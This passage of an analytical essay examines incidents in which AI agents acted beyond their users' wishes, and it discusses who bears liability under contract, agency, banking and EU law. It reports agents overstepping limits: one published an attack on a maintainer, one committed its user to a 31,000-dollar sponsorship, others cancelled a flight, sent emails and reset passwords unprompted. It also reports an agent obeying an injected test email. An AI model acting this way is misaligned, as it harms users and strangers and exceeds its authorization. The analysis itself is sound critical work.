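The activity record makes it very unlikely that someone typed everything by hand, but it can't rule out a single instruction from the operator. The operator could have read about the rejection, told the agent to write something nasty about Shambaugh, and then left it to run, and the record would look much the same. In a comment on Schneier's *Malicious AI* (2026), Daniel Feenberg argued that nobody can call the agent autonomous without seeing its prompt.

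The operator's statement is only weak evidence, because someone who had ordered the attack would also have good reason to deny it and could do so anonymously without consequences. The most likely explanation is still that no one ordered the attack. That fits the agent's round-the-clock activity and its personality file, and the operator had little to gain from a quarrel over a minor patch. A complete log of the operator's messages to the agent could show whether this is right.

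Shambaugh thought that whether a person had ordered the attack mattered less than people assumed. If someone did, then anyone can now harass a stranger with little effort and without being traced. If no one did, then ordinary software attacked a man because he obstructed it. He asked which was worse but didn't answer.

However, the operator's share of the blame depends a good deal on whether they maliciously ordered the attack or carelessly left an aggressive agent unattended.

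### People who had agreed to nothing

Yue accepted some risk when she connected OpenClaw to her inbox, but the gym customer and Shambaugh hadn't agreed to any. They couldn't change the agents' settings, read their logs or switch them off.

Isolating the agent didn't protect strangers either. Unlike Yue, MJ Rathbun's operator gave the agent its own machine and accounts, which, as intended, kept it from leaking the operator's personal data. But this kind of isolation protects only the person who sets it up. The agent could still reach GitHub and publish a blog, and that was enough for it to harm Shambaugh.

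A user's permission also doesn't settle whether an agent has wronged a third party. If Bird had told his agent to delete the customer's place, the agent would have stayed within its authorization scope, but the customer would have lost just as much. Bird could authorize actions in his own account, but he had no authority over a stranger's place in the queue. The same holds for Shambaugh, if the operator did order the attack, and for people whose personal data an agent sends to strangers.

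Shambaugh knew about the attack almost at once and could answer it in public, though for days he did not know who was behind it. The gym customer probably never learned why the place had gone, since only Bird knew, and he had moved up a place because of it.

Bird reported the flaw, but a user in a case like this can benefit from staying quiet, and the person who lost out doesn't know there is anything to complain about. So such incidents are probably more common than the few that reach the news.

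### Who should answer for it?

"Software is not a legal person," Hayden Delaney, a technology lawyer at the Australian firm Thomsons, told ABC, so the agent can't be liable. He said liability could fall on the user, the designer of the agent software, the developer of the model, or the operator of the vulnerable website. Existing law could apply to someone who acted recklessly or a business that supplied a defective service. According to Delaney, much depends on what the user authorized, what risks anyone could reasonably have anticipated, and whether the conduct took place in trade or commerce. He called this an "unknown area" of Australian law. Purchases raise further questions because they also involve a seller.

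Users choose to run an agent, decide what it can access and benefit from the results. Feenberg compared AI to a typewriter, which can't take responsibility for what someone types on it. The comparison fits an operator who orders an attack, but it fits Bird's case less well because a typewriter doesn't add text that its user didn't type.

Delaney's question about anticipated risks gives a better way to divide the blame. Bird could hardly have expected his first request to uncover a security flaw, but he had less excuse by the time he asked about the waiting list. MJ Rathbun's operator has a weaker defence than Bird at every point. The operator released an agent with an inflated opinion of itself among volunteers who hadn't agreed to take part in an experiment, and didn't stop it when it attacked one of them. In a GitHub comment defending itself, the agent asked what an operator can do beyond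 adding a note to its instructions, but its operator could also have turned it off.

The model's developer is the only one of the four who can change how the model behaves for every user. Aikido's nine runs out of ten suggest that Claude Opus 4.6 readily exploits a flaw of this kind when OpenClaw gives it the chance, and that Bird's set-up wasn't unusual. But a developer can't easily tell from a few commands whether a user has permission, because a security tester hired by the gym would send the same ones.

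OpenClaw isn't Anthropic's product either. When an agent switches between several companies' models, as MJ Rathbun did, it is hard even to tell whose model wrote an offending post. Shambaugh adds that big companies' safeguards can't restrain freely available models that people run on their own computers.

The makers of the agent software could require approval before any action that can't be undone, and could stop an agent from rewriting its own personality file. Dania Durnas, a writer at Aikido whom Shambaugh quotes, thinks making OpenClaw fully safe is a lost cause because "it's only useful when it's dangerous". That seems too pessimistic for these two cases. An agent that can't cancel a stranger's booking is just as useful for getting its user into a class, and one that can't publish a blog without approval can still write code. But laws about businesses that supply defective services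 don't fit a free program well, so its makers may have little legal reason to add these limits.

Barlow blamed the gym's system, which should never have been so easy to break. Gupta suggests that many small businesses have the same weakness. Fixing it would protect customers from every agent, and from dishonest people too. But a missing check doesn't entitle anyone to take a customer's place.

Better security would not have protected Shambaugh. Matplotlib had a clear rule and a person enforcing it. The agent wrote an insulting article and put it online, which anyone can do without breaking into anything.

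Shambaugh proposes rules that would make agents identify themselves, make their operators traceable and liable, and oblige platforms such as GitHub to enforce these requirements. He contrasted his attacker with Ars Technica, a technology news site that covered the affair. Its reporter had used AI, which invented quotations from Shambaugh. Readers complained, the site retracted the article and the reporter apologised under his own name. Shambaugh saw this as the system working, because people knew whom to hold to account.

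Nobody could do the same with MJ Rathbun. Its operator came forward voluntarily but remained anonymous. Rules on identification would help with people like Bird, who use agents openly and mean no harm. Someone who runs a free model on a home computer and wants to stay hidden could ignore the rules, unless platforms found their own way to detect such agents.

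## Purchases and promises the user never approved

When an agent commits its user to a payment, the seller has the user's name, and often their card number, and expects to be paid. In three cases from 2026, people asked agents to arrange a speech, fill a grocery order and look for a swimsuit, and each was billed for something they hadn't meant to buy.

### A sponsorship agreed overnight

In January, Sebastian Heyneman, the founder of a tiny start-up in San Francisco, asked his agent to arrange for him to speak at the World Economic Forum in Davos, Switzerland, and went to bed. The agent, which ran on Tasklet, a product of the start-up Shortwave, searched the web for people connected with the event and texted them. After a long exchange with a businessman in Switzerland, it got Heyneman a speaking place, but it also agreed to pay 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000) for a corporate sponsorship,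 against his original instructions. The New York Times reported the story in March, and The Star's *AI agents* reprints it.

When Heyneman told the organisers he couldn't pay, they threatened to bar him from the event, and he ended up paying nearly €4,000 (about $4,600) just to attend. The newspaper didn't print the text messages or his instructions, so readers can't tell whether he had set a spending limit, ruled out sponsorship or said something vaguer about money.

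Heyneman had asked for a speaking place, so the agent was authorized to find contacts, write to them and ask about terms. It went beyond that when it sent the message accepting the sponsorship. But the harness treats asking what a sponsorship costs and agreeing to buy one as the same action, because both are calls to the messaging tool that differ only in their wording. An approval prompt before each payment wouldn't have helped either, because the agent only promised to pay that night.

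Andrew Lee, Shortwave's founder, would let an agent draft any number of emails but not send one "without checking with you first". That rule would have prevented the sponsorship, but it would also have stopped the negotiation at the first message, since Heyneman was asleep. A compromise would let the agent ask questions freely but hold back any message that accepts terms. A program would then have to recognise an acceptance, and people often accept with a phrase like "sounds great, see you there".

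### Seventy-two eggs

Matt Smith, who works at the investment firm Rebellionaire, gave an agent a photo of his shopping list and received four cartons of 18 eggs. *AI Agent Can’t Explain Why It Randomly Ordered its Human Meat Proxy* (Landymore, 2026) describes their exchange, part of which Smith posted on X. The agent first suggested that it had misread the line for eggs. When Smith replied that the list had no such line, it answered, "Then I added them without any reason, and that's on me." Like the apology from Yue's agent, this answer is poor evidence of the cause, which might have been an old order or a note in the agent's memory.

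Smith seems to have placed the order for the eggs, although according to Landymore's headline the agent did. In the screenshot, the agent wrote that it had put them "in the cart you checked out". Smith corrected the agent about the list but doesn't seem to have corrected it about the checkout. Adding an item to a cart doesn't commit anyone to buying it, so the commitment would have been made when Smith checked out.

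He could easily have missed the eggs. Someone checking a grocery cart against a list looks for missing items, and eggs are an ordinary thing to find in a cart. A quantity of four doesn't stand out unless the shopper also notices the carton size.

The Washington Post's *I let ChatGPT’s new ‘agent’ manage my life* (2025) describes an earlier egg purchase. A journalist asked Operator, an early OpenAI agent, to find cheap eggs nearby. In under ten minutes it had bought a dozen with his credit card and arranged delivery, for $31. He had never asked it to buy any, and it didn't ask for his approval, so unlike Smith he had no chance to catch the mistake.

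### The replacement swimsuit

The third case is the most thinly documented. InternetUA's *ШІ-агенти зливають особисті дані та купують без дозволу* (2026), a Ukrainian news item from 9 October, reports that a woman who had returned a swimsuit wanted an agent only to find a replacement. The agent committed her to a purchase by ordering one without the usual confirmation, and paid with the money from her refund. The item covers the case in one sentence, doesn't name the agent or the shop, and credits another Ukrainian site, so the details could easily have changed in the retelling. But the failure is the same one that The Washington Post's journalist described first-hand.

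Her wording may have contributed. Shops usually "replace" a returned item by sending another one, so the agent could have read her request to find a replacement as part of an exchange she had already agreed to. The refund may also have made the purchase easier. If the shop held it as credit, the agent could have checked out without entering a card number, the step at which many shops ask the customer to confirm.

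Nobody knows how often agents buy things that their users only wanted them to find. The payments company Visa sent several agents shopping for things like televisions and laptops, and they failed nearly half the time (Roberts, 2026, *AI agents went shopping for TVs and laptops*). Google's Gemini and Meta's Muse did best. But an agent can fail at shopping in many ways without buying something unwanted, so the failure rate is better evidence of how competent agents are than of how often they overstep.

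### Actual and apparent authority

If Heyneman had given the job to a human assistant, lawyers would start with the law of agency, which determines when one person's promise binds another. The standard American summary of that law is the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, published in 2006 by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and law professors.

An assistant has actual authority to do something if they reasonably believe, based on what the principal has told them, that the principal wants it done. The principal doesn't have to mention it explicitly. For example, someone whose job is to book the boss's travel can normally pay for a taxi.

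Apparent authority exists when a third party reasonably believes, because of something the principal said or did, that the assistant may act for the principal. Suppose a company makes someone its head of purchasing but privately forbids her to spend more than $10,000. If she signs a $15,000 order with a supplier who doesn't know about the limit, the company probably has to pay, because it gave her the title and could have told the supplier. It can then try to recover its loss from her, because she broke her instructions.

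Apparent authority therefore separates two questions that users tend to run together. An agent can overstep, and its principal can still owe the money.

However, a program isn't an agent in this legal sense. The *Restatement* treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them, even when the programs malfunction. This can leave users worse off than if the software were legally an agent. A company can argue that its head of purchasing exceeded her authority and that the supplier should have known. But if software is only a tool, the messages it sends are the users' own, much as letters are, and their instructions to it are like private intentions that the recipient couldn't see. They also can't recover the loss from the tool, so they would have to pursue its maker, whose terms of service probably limit what it owes them.

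### Contracts that no person read

Heyneman was asleep when his agent made the deal, but in the United States that isn't a defence by itself. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that every state except New York has adopted, defines an "electronic agent" as a program that acts without a person reviewing each step. Under the Act, two such programs can form a contract even if no person knew about it or read the terms, and a program can also form a contract with a person.

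The drafters mainly had simpler systems in mind, such as a warehouse program that orders more boxes when stocks run low. The company that sets up such a program chooses the supplier and the quantity in advance, so it makes sense to hold the company to the order. Heyneman, by contrast, chose neither the businessman nor the price. The official comments on the model law do discuss future programs that learn and act autonomously, but leave it to the courts to adapt the definition to them.

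The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 contains a similar rule. Nobody can reject a contract solely because a program helped to form it, so long as the program's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". The Act doesn't settle whether a particular promise counts as the user's, so a court has to decide that under the law of agency or ordinary contract law.

The model law also lets individuals undo some mistakes. If a shopper types 100 instead of 10 on a website that offers no chance to correct the order, she can usually cancel it by telling the seller promptly and returning the goods unused. But the rule covers a person's error in dealing with someone else's program, and it doesn't clearly extend to a user whose own agent buys the wrong thing.

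### Did Heyneman owe the 24,000 francs?

Under the American rules, he clearly hadn't given actual authority, at least if his instructions were as plain as the newspaper's account suggests. Given those instructions, no reasonable assistant would have thought he wanted to spend money he didn't have.

The rest depends on what the Swiss businessman saw. If the texts appeared to come from Heyneman himself, the organisers have a strong case. They accepted a company founder's offer to sponsor an event and had no reason to suspect that he knew nothing about it. Heyneman made that impression possible by letting software write to strangers on his behalf. A court might treat this as apparent authority or treat the texts as his own, and he would probably lose either way.

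Heyneman's position is better if the agent introduced itself as an AI assistant. A human assistant who arranges meetings doesn't normally have the power to commit an employer to $31,000, and a careful businessman would ask the boss to confirm. It seems fair to expect at least as much care from someone who knows he is negotiating with a program at night. Heyneman could also argue that the agreement was a mistake and that the other side had reason to know it, for example if the agent had said earlier that there was no money for a sponsorship.

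Heyneman's response the next morning also matters, because a principal who learns of an unauthorized deal and accepts its benefits ratifies it, meaning he adopts it as if he had approved it from the start. If Heyneman had gone to Davos and spoken as a sponsor, he would have had trouble denying the debt. But he told the organisers that he couldn't pay, and the smaller sum looks more like payment under a new arrangement than part-payment under the old one.

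This analysis uses American law, and the organisers might well have insisted on Swiss law. Neither mattered much in practice, because an overseas lawsuit over $31,000 would have been slow and expensive, and the organisers could keep him out of the event at no cost. He paid about 15% of what the agent had promised, and he may have had to pay some of that to attend anyway.

Human employees make mistakes too, as Kyle Wild, a software engineer in Berkeley who lets an agent pay his parking tickets and text his friends, told The New York Times. The law already makes employers pay for many of those mistakes. But an employer can usually judge how far to trust a person from their job, their record and how they react when a deal grows larger than expected. Most human assistants would have woken Heyneman, or at least waited until morning, before promising a sum he couldn't pay.

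### Why a refund may be hard to get

Most unwanted purchases by agents will be card payments to shops, and the buyer's instinct is to report an unauthorized payment to the bank. American law protects people well against thieves who use their cards, but less well when the customer gave someone access.

The Electronic Fund Transfer Act is the main law covering debit cards and bank transfers. It limits what customers lose to unauthorized transfers, often to $50 if they report a lost or stolen card quickly. But the limit doesn't apply if the customer gave the person who made the transfer the card, code or other means of access, unless the customer had already told the bank that this person may no longer use the account. In an example from the official commentary on the act's regulation, a relative or co-worker goes beyond what the customer allowed, and the customer bears the whole loss.

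The commentary concerns people, and nobody can be sure how courts will apply it to programs, but the obvious ways of applying it don't help the user. If the company that runs the agent counts as the person with access, the customer supplied that access. If the agent is merely a tool, the customer made the transfer. The case is different when a criminal takes over the agent by prompt injection, because the customer never gave the criminal access. However, the bank may see the same login whether or not the agent was hijacked.

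The Truth in Lending Act caps a credit card holder's liability at $50 for "unauthorized use", which means use by someone who has no actual, implied or apparent authority and from which the cardholder gets no benefit. In *Martin v. American Express* (1978), a man had lent his card to a business associate and told him to charge no more than $500. He had also written to American Express asking it to limit the account to $1,000. The associate charged about $5,300, and an Alabama appeals court held that this was not unauthorized use, because the cardholder had handed over the card voluntarily. If a court treats an agent the same way, a user who told it not to spend more than $500 could dispute the excess with the agent's maker but not with the bank.

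Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?* reaches much the same conclusion about banks. "If you authorize AI to act, the banks view it as your responsibility," Aaron Painter, chief executive of the identity-checking company Nametag, told the magazine. Painter's business would gain from stricter checks on agents, but his description fits the statutes. Kiplinger describes American Express as the only card provider that protects customers against incorrect purchases by AI.

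A credit card customer can still dispute a charge in writing if she didn't accept the goods, so she has a better case if she sends an unwanted swimsuit straight back than if she wears it. If the refund in the Ukrainian story was store credit, the card and bank rules probably wouldn't apply, and the customer would depend on the shop's returns policy. Smith seems unlikely to get his money back, because he checked out the cart himself, the shop delivered exactly what was in it, and few grocers accept returned eggs.

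Painter advises people to give an agent a separate account with a small balance, or access that lets it read but not pay. An agent can't spend money it can't reach, so no one has to decide what the user authorized. These limits would not have helped Heyneman, whose agent promised far more money than he had.

### The banks' objections

In September, a coalition of global banks warned that AI shopping could outpace consumer protections and expose card details (Revell, 2026, *Banks warn AI shopping agents could increase risk of scams*). By late October, Bank of America was telling customers to stop giving agents their banking passwords (Collins, 2026, *Bank of America tells customers to stop sharing banking passwords*).

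In *Your AI assistant is acting in your name. Who signed off?* (2026), Miriam Vogel, who heads EqualAI, which promotes AI governance, describes the quarrel that followed. JPMorgan Chase's Jamie Dimon refuses to let unvetted outside agents into the bank, and the head of the broker Schwab says it is blocking unauthorized ones. In one case, an agent had telephoned a bank without authorization to file a complaint. David Sacks, a White House adviser, countered that customers had shared their data willingly and that the logins were "in no way cyberattacks".

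Vogel thinks each side has a point, and part of the problem is that "authorized" has several meanings here. The customer may have authorized the agent to log in when the bank had not, or may have authorized the login but not the purchase. A bank can therefore treat an agent as an intruder when it logs in and as the customer's representative when the customer asks for a refund. These positions are legally consistent, but a customer who encounters both could understandably feel cheated.

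Makers of agents may find it harder to avoid liability in California. Vogel notes that state law now prevents companies from escaping civil liability by arguing that an AI acted autonomously. The statute covers those who used the AI as well as those who developed it, so a user sued by a third party can't rely on that argument either. The statute doesn't decide how the maker and the user should share the loss.

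### The shirt that nobody was supposed to buy

Before anyone can decide how to split a loss, they have to establish what the user asked for. In *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (Luitel, 2026), Aashis Luitel, who teaches AI at the University of the Cumberlands in Kentucky, gives the example of a user who tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it, and the agent orders one anyway.

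A user may dispute a charge for something they told their agent not to buy. The shop has a record of an order from the user's account, the agent company has a record of the instruction, and the payment company has a record of the charge. All three records may be accurate, but nothing connects the charge to the task the user set.

The gap comes from how websites give programs access. Many use OAuth, a standard that gives an approved program a token that works like a temporary pass, instead of the user's password. The user may have approved the token weeks ago for shopping in general. If the user tells the agent today not to buy, only the agent company has that instruction. If the agent tries to buy anyway, the shop receives a valid token and completes the sale.

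Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is a set of shared technical rules meant to close part of this gap. In the version Google released in September 2025, the main records are called mandates. An intent mandate sets out what the user wants and any limits, such as a maximum price. A cart mandate lists the exact items and price the user approved. A payment mandate shows the bank and card network that an agent took part and whether the user was present. Each carries a digital signature, a code that lets others check who issued the record and whether anyone has changed it.

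AP2 could work well in the case of the shirt. The user never approved a cart or signed an intent mandate that allowed a purchase, so a shop that required either would refuse the order. If the shop accepted the order anyway, the missing mandate would support the user in a dispute.

But this works only if the purchase goes through AP2. An agent that can use a shop's website with a saved card can still check out as a person would, leaving no mandate to show what the user wanted. The shop couldn't conclude from the missing mandate that the user had forbidden the sale, because ordinary customers don't have mandates either.

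Mistakes can also happen before anyone signs. Suppose the agent turns "find a shirt for less than $30" into a mandate to buy one for less than $30, and the user taps "approve" without reading it closely. AP2 would then hold strong evidence that the user had agreed to the purchase. A signature can prove that someone approved a record from a particular device or account, but not that they understood it or that it matched what they had typed. Luitel suggests keeping the user's original words next to the structured mandate so an investigator could compare the two.

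The same problem would have hurt Smith. Under AP2 he would presumably have signed for a cart containing 72 eggs, giving the shop better proof against him. AP2 would have helped the woman with the swimsuit if the shop had required a signed cart. It would have made no difference to Heyneman, because his agent committed him in a text message and never reached a checkout.

Luitel adds that AP2 doesn't specify who bears a loss, how long each company must keep its records or how anyone can retrieve them later. He proposes giving each task a reference number that would be attached to every request and appear in the records of the agent company, the shop and the payment company. The shop would check the user's limits before taking the money, and the user would get a plain receipt showing, for example, that the agent had tried to check out and the shop had refused. The number would have to be short-lived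 because companies could also use it to track a person across sites.

This design is sensible, but shops would have to install new checks whose main effect is to turn away paying customers' agents. They have little reason to do so while the user usually bears the loss. A rule that made the shop or its payment company pay whenever there was no valid mandate would quickly give shops a reason to install them.

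### The AI AGENT Act

Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, introduced the AI AGENT Act (S. 5051) on 21 July 2026. It defines a "custodial user agent" as one that a user has authorized to act for them in a transparent, documented, limited and revocable way. According to Luitel, the bill would generally require such agents to keep real-time records of what they do for users. It would also direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology to identify or develop ways of verifying that a user authorized an agent and of keeping records that others can audit.

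Such records would help reconstruct all three cases. Heyneman could show exactly what his agent had promised and what he had told it beforehand, and Smith might learn where the eggs came from. But the bill wouldn't expressly require the agent company, the shop and the payment company to link their records, so the user in the shirt example could still end up with three accurate but unconnected records.

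NIST has started related work on how an agent can prove its authority and how that authority can be linked to a person. Under its draft concept paper from February 2026, the first phase would cover agents working inside organisations, which have more control over both the agents and the systems they use. NIST left agents from untrusted outside sources for later, and for a shop, these include a stranger's personal agent.

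The bill doesn't appear to have come to a vote in either chamber. Unless both chambers pass it before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, Warner or another member will have to introduce it again.

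## Instinct and Muse: consumer assistants with access to whole accounts

Heyneman gave his agent one job for one night, whereas Instinct and Muse, two consumer assistants released in 2026, have standing access to people's accounts and can act at any hour without a new request. Early users of both soon reported actions they hadn't approved. Some cut the assistant off and others kept using it, so their reports are also evidence of how much people will tolerate outside a laboratory.

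### What Instinct can reach

Spear Street Technology of San Francisco makes Instinct. Noah Shinn, a former research scientist at the software company Sierra, registered the company in April, according to *Official Instinct Breakdown (2026)* (Zeeb, 2026). People text Instinct through iMessage or WhatsApp, or call it, and it works on its own cloud computer with a browser and stored login details. In August it was free but available by invitation only. Zeeb writes for Vellum, which sells a rival assistant, and prefers Vellum's, but Zeeb's description of what Instinct can access agrees with Spear Street's own policy.

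Under Instinct's *Privacy Policy* (2026), a user who links Google Workspace gives the company access to Gmail, Calendar, Drive, Docs, Sheets, Slides and Tasks together. Users can also share passwords, card details, private messages, audio and their exact location. One of the policy's examples is booking a medical appointment, which would involve health information.

Screenshots of Instinct's terms of service spread on X in August. Captain Compliance's *Instinct’s AI Assistant Can Book the Table* quotes a clause that lets the agent enter into "agreements, commitments, or transactions" that bind the user. Another clause gives Instinct a "perpetual and irrevocable" licence to use people's material, including for training AI models. Captain Compliance sells privacy services, so it has a reason to dwell on alarming clauses, but Zeeb describes the same ones and adds that the terms make users responsible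 for the consequences of the agent's actions.

Users can opt out of future training, but the company may keep using models it has already trained on their data. It promises not to train on anything it receives through Google Workspace. Zeeb found no similar promise for Microsoft accounts or messaging apps, so the company could treat the same email differently depending on whether it went to Gmail or Outlook.

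### Two emails sent too early

Katie Jacobs Stanton, founder of the investment firm Moxxie Ventures, reported that Instinct had sent an email from her account without checking with her. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1674* (2026) dates the incident to 21 August. Stanton called the email "innocuous" and the agent "a little naughty", but she told the agent that it had broken her trust, and she disconnected her email.

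The only evidence for this is her own post, but a similar report in October makes it more believable. In *I've been using an AI agent for a month*, Bhatia (2026) describes drafting a reply to a company's press representative with Instinct's help. Instinct sent the reply while Bhatia was still working on the wording.

Gmail couldn't have prevented either email, because it accepts any message sent with the token Google issued when the user connected the account, whether or not the user has seen the message. Only Instinct can check individual emails, either through the model's judgement or an approval prompt.

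Instinct's main attraction is that it seldom stops to ask for approval. Zeeb, who is otherwise critical, calls finishing jobs its "defining trait" and says it continues where most assistants would stop to confirm. Approval is also hard to recognise in a text conversation. If a user replies to a draft with "that's better", the model could take this as permission to send it.

The agent overstepped in both cases, although the company could argue that the users had authorized the emails by accepting terms that let the agent act for them. Accepting a general clause at sign-up is poor evidence that someone wanted a particular email sent, especially while they were still writing it.

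### How one inbox opens other accounts

Anita Kirkovska, another early tester, asked Instinct to book a restaurant table through Resy. Resy emailed her a sign-up code, which Instinct read in her inbox and used to finish the booking. She got her table, but according to Captain Compliance the episode worried her, which is an example of delegation regret or something close to it.

Her worry was reasonable, because websites treat access to an inbox as proof of identity. An agent that can read someone's mail but doesn't know their password for a shop can click "forgot password", follow the link in the shop's email and choose a new password. According to Zeeb, the investor Anish Acharya reported that Instinct had reset a password by itself to complete a purchase when a site blocked it. So a person who connects Gmail to get a morning summary has also, in practice, given the agent a way into most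 accounts that use that address.

Alex Cohen, co-founder of the start-up Hello Patient, tested Instinct for prompt injection by emailing instructions to himself. Instinct followed them and returned a summary of his open tasks, and Cohen deleted his account. Nobody seems to have reported a real attack of this kind on Instinct. But a stranger could have sent the same email, and an agent that can reset passwords could do much more damage.

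### Mail that remained after the user disconnected

Claire Vo, who founded an AI product, disconnected Instinct from her Google account at 11 am. At 2 pm it sent her a summary of her inbox. When she asked why, the agent replied that it had stored her emails in plain text so that it could search them later.

An agent's explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence, as the apology from Yue's agent showed, but Vo also checked the data she exported from Instinct. According to Zeeb, Vo found the full text of messages there and at first couldn't delete them. The product designer Peter Yang separately found that Instinct wouldn't delete his Gmail records when he asked. The company then added a tool for deleting such data. This is the best supported of the complaints about Instinct, because two users reported the problem and the company fixed it.

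Disconnecting an account cancels the token, so Google rejects any further requests from the app. It doesn't delete copies the app made while the token was valid. Keeping copies is useful to companies because they can search years of mail faster in their own database than through repeated requests to Google. Vo's summary most likely came from such a copy, in which case it would have left out anything that arrived after 11.

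Instinct still treats disconnection and deletion as separate steps. Users can withdraw Google access in the settings or by telling the agent, but to remove stored data they have to request its deletion or delete their account. Bhatia complained in October that disconnecting doesn't delete anything automatically, but cited Vo's post as evidence, so the complaint isn't a third independent case.

Other companies' agents work in a similar way. OpenAI's "dots", a set of always-on assistants, can share memory with ChatGPT. Sataua (2026), in *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man’s house*, reports that a user can switch the sharing off, but that this doesn't delete what the agent has already received. Ebrahim Bagheri, who studies information at the University of Toronto, told Sataua that there is "no taking back" data an agent has seen. He gave the example of a credit card, saying an agent can take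 in the whole transaction history within a second. This applies when a user connects the card account, since a card number alone doesn't reveal past purchases.

Veronica Rivera of Georgia Tech, whom Sataua also interviewed, compares using an agent to giving someone "your keys and a to-do list". The comparison explains the unapproved emails well, since someone with a key can use it for any purpose. It fits Vo's case less well, because taking back access doesn't recover information that has already been copied.

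### A cancelled flight and a $200 restaurant fee

Two more serious complaints have much weaker evidence. One user asked Instinct to look up the cancellation terms for a flight, and it cancelled the flight. A man in Los Angeles had to pay $200 after Instinct made a restaurant reservation he hadn't authorized. Both come from Direct Message News' *A 23-year-old's AI assistant is now seeking a valuation near Lufthansa's* (2026), an unsigned article that relies on a single X post for each.

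The flight story is at least easy to explain, because airlines often show the cost of cancelling only after the customer has started to cancel. An agent looking for the terms may therefore have to click through the same pages as one cancelling the flight. A person slows down at the last button, but an agent that misjudges which page it has reached can press it and irreversibly cancel a flight the user had only asked about. According to Direct Message News, Instinct cancelled before it had shown the user the cost.

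The restaurant story is less clear because the $200 is a no-show fee in the article's headline but a cancellation fee in its text. If it was a no-show fee, the man may not have known about the reservation until the charge appeared. If it was a cancellation fee, he or the agent presumably cancelled the table too late.

Direct Message News also reports that Resy temporarily suspended a user's account because Instinct had bombarded the service with reservation attempts. Restaurants and booking services see only the customer's account, so they punish the customer for the agent's behaviour.

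### A buyer at the door

In late September, Matt Robb, a Toronto content creator who reviews consumer technology, let Muse handle the bargaining for a keyboard he wanted to sell on Facebook Marketplace. Within a day, Muse had accepted an offer, given the buyer Robb's home address and arranged a pickup. The buyer came to the house late at night, and Muse messaged him "Yep, I'm here!" from Robb's account. Robb wasn't there and hadn't known anyone was coming.

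Sellers on Marketplace routinely give buyers their addresses, so the address wasn't strictly secret. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum argues that privacy depends on whether information moves in a way that suits the setting it came from, a standard she calls contextual integrity. For example, a shopper gives a store an address for a delivery. A seller may give a buyer the same address, but normally after choosing a time and deciding that the buyer seems safe. Some sellers prefer to meet in a car park.

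A person easily keeps these settings apart. An agent that shops, sells and answers messages may store the user's address in its notes like any other fact, with no record of who may be given it. When a buyer asks where to collect a keyboard, the address is the correct answer. This is only a likely explanation, because it isn't clear where Muse got Robb's address.

The message at the door was a separate failure, which Robb said was "almost like teasing the guy". Muse presumably had no information about whether Robb was at home. But a language model produces text that fits the conversation, and when a buyer writes that he has arrived, sellers usually reply that they are there too.

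Sood (2026), in *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents*, considered it unclear whether Muse had exceeded its permissions or acted on authorization it already had. If Robb had told Muse to complete the sale, he may have implicitly allowed it to give out a pickup address. Even on that reading, Muse failed at the job because it arranged a pickup without telling Robb, who had to be there to hand over the goods.

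The story rests on Robb's account and the screenshots he posted. He had described himself as "a guinea pig" for the experiment, and he makes content about technology, so a surprising result is useful to him. But Meta investigated and contacted him to discuss what had gone wrong, which it probably wouldn't have done if the messages were fake. Meta doesn't appear to have published its findings. Robb and the buyer reconciled.

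### Telling people that a machine is calling

The message came from Robb's account, so the buyer had no obvious way to tell that Muse had written it. Article 50 of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, has required providers to prevent this kind of confusion since 2 August 2026. They must design systems that deal directly with people so that those people learn they are dealing with an AI. Constantin explains that the system must make this clear at the start, unless it would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed person. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

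Instinct's telephone calls fit this description closely, because it has its own phone and rings businesses directly. If it called a restaurant in Lyon to book a table, it would have to tell whoever answered that it was an AI, even though that person had never signed up for Instinct. The company could hardly rely on the exception for obvious cases. Bhatia, who knew what Instinct was, had at times almost forgotten that it wasn't a person, and a busy waiter would have less reason to suspect that the caller was an AI.

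Constantin notes that Instinct hasn't said whether it operates in Europe. That may not matter much, because the duty also binds providers based elsewhere, and the AI Act covers foreign systems whose output people use in the EU. A Californian who has Instinct book a hotel in Lisbon could therefore make the company subject to the Act. A short grace period that ran until 2 December covered only the marking of AI-generated content by systems already on the market, so it never applied to calls.

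Constantin cites a Reuters report that Meta was testing the use of human contractors to place Muse's calls and had switched the option on for half its employees. If a person calls the restaurant, Article 50 presumably doesn't require a disclosure, but a stranger then handles the user's request.

When an agent discloses that it is an AI, third parties can be more careful. For example, a buyer arranging a late pickup can ask whether the owner has agreed to it. The disclosure duty doesn't protect Stanton or Vo, who already knew they were using an AI, and it doesn't require the agent to reveal whether its user approved the booking.

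### Who left and who stayed

| User | What the agent did | What the user did next |
|---|---|---|
| Stanton | Sent a harmless email without asking | Disconnected her email |
| Bhatia | Sent a reply before the draft was approved | Kept using Instinct and told it always to ask first |
| Cohen | Followed instructions planted in a test email | Deleted his account |
| Yang | Wouldn't delete stored mail | Complained publicly, then reported the new deletion tool |
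| Robb | Gave a buyer his address and arranged a pickup | Posted screenshots and spoke to Meta |

Stanton and Bhatia make the most useful comparison because both had an email go out too early, and neither suffered any harm. Stanton wrote that one unauthorized action "can reset that trust to zero". Bhatia was uneasy about the access too, but was planning a wedding, had fallen behind on email, and by then relied on Instinct for a morning digest, insurance quotes and claims for missing airline points. People seem to forgive an agent more when it saves them more work.

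Bhatia's remedy is also weaker than Stanton's, which blocks the agent's access to an account so that it can't send email from it. Bhatia's relies on an instruction to ask first, and the experiments on Yue's case showed how easily an agent can lose or ignore such an instruction. Instinct keeps everything in one continuous conversation, so the history is more likely to grow long and old instructions are more likely to be lost, unless the company stores them separately.

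If most people reacted as Stanton did, even a reliable agent would lose users quickly. The investor Sheel Mohnot reported that Instinct completed 15 jobs in his first five days with it, including getting his Comcast bill lowered. At that rate, he would give it about 90 jobs a month. If it overstepped in one job out of 100, independently each time, about 60% of users as busy as Mohnot would experience at least one unauthorized action within a month.

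Many users had only praise. One, who writes the financial technology newsletter Fintech Brain Food, had Instinct book a family Sunday lunch at a local pub with an awkward web form. A few days later the writer texted, "You know that thing we did? Move it back 90 minutes." Instinct understood because it remembered the earlier booking, but that kind of memory also made Vo uncomfortable.

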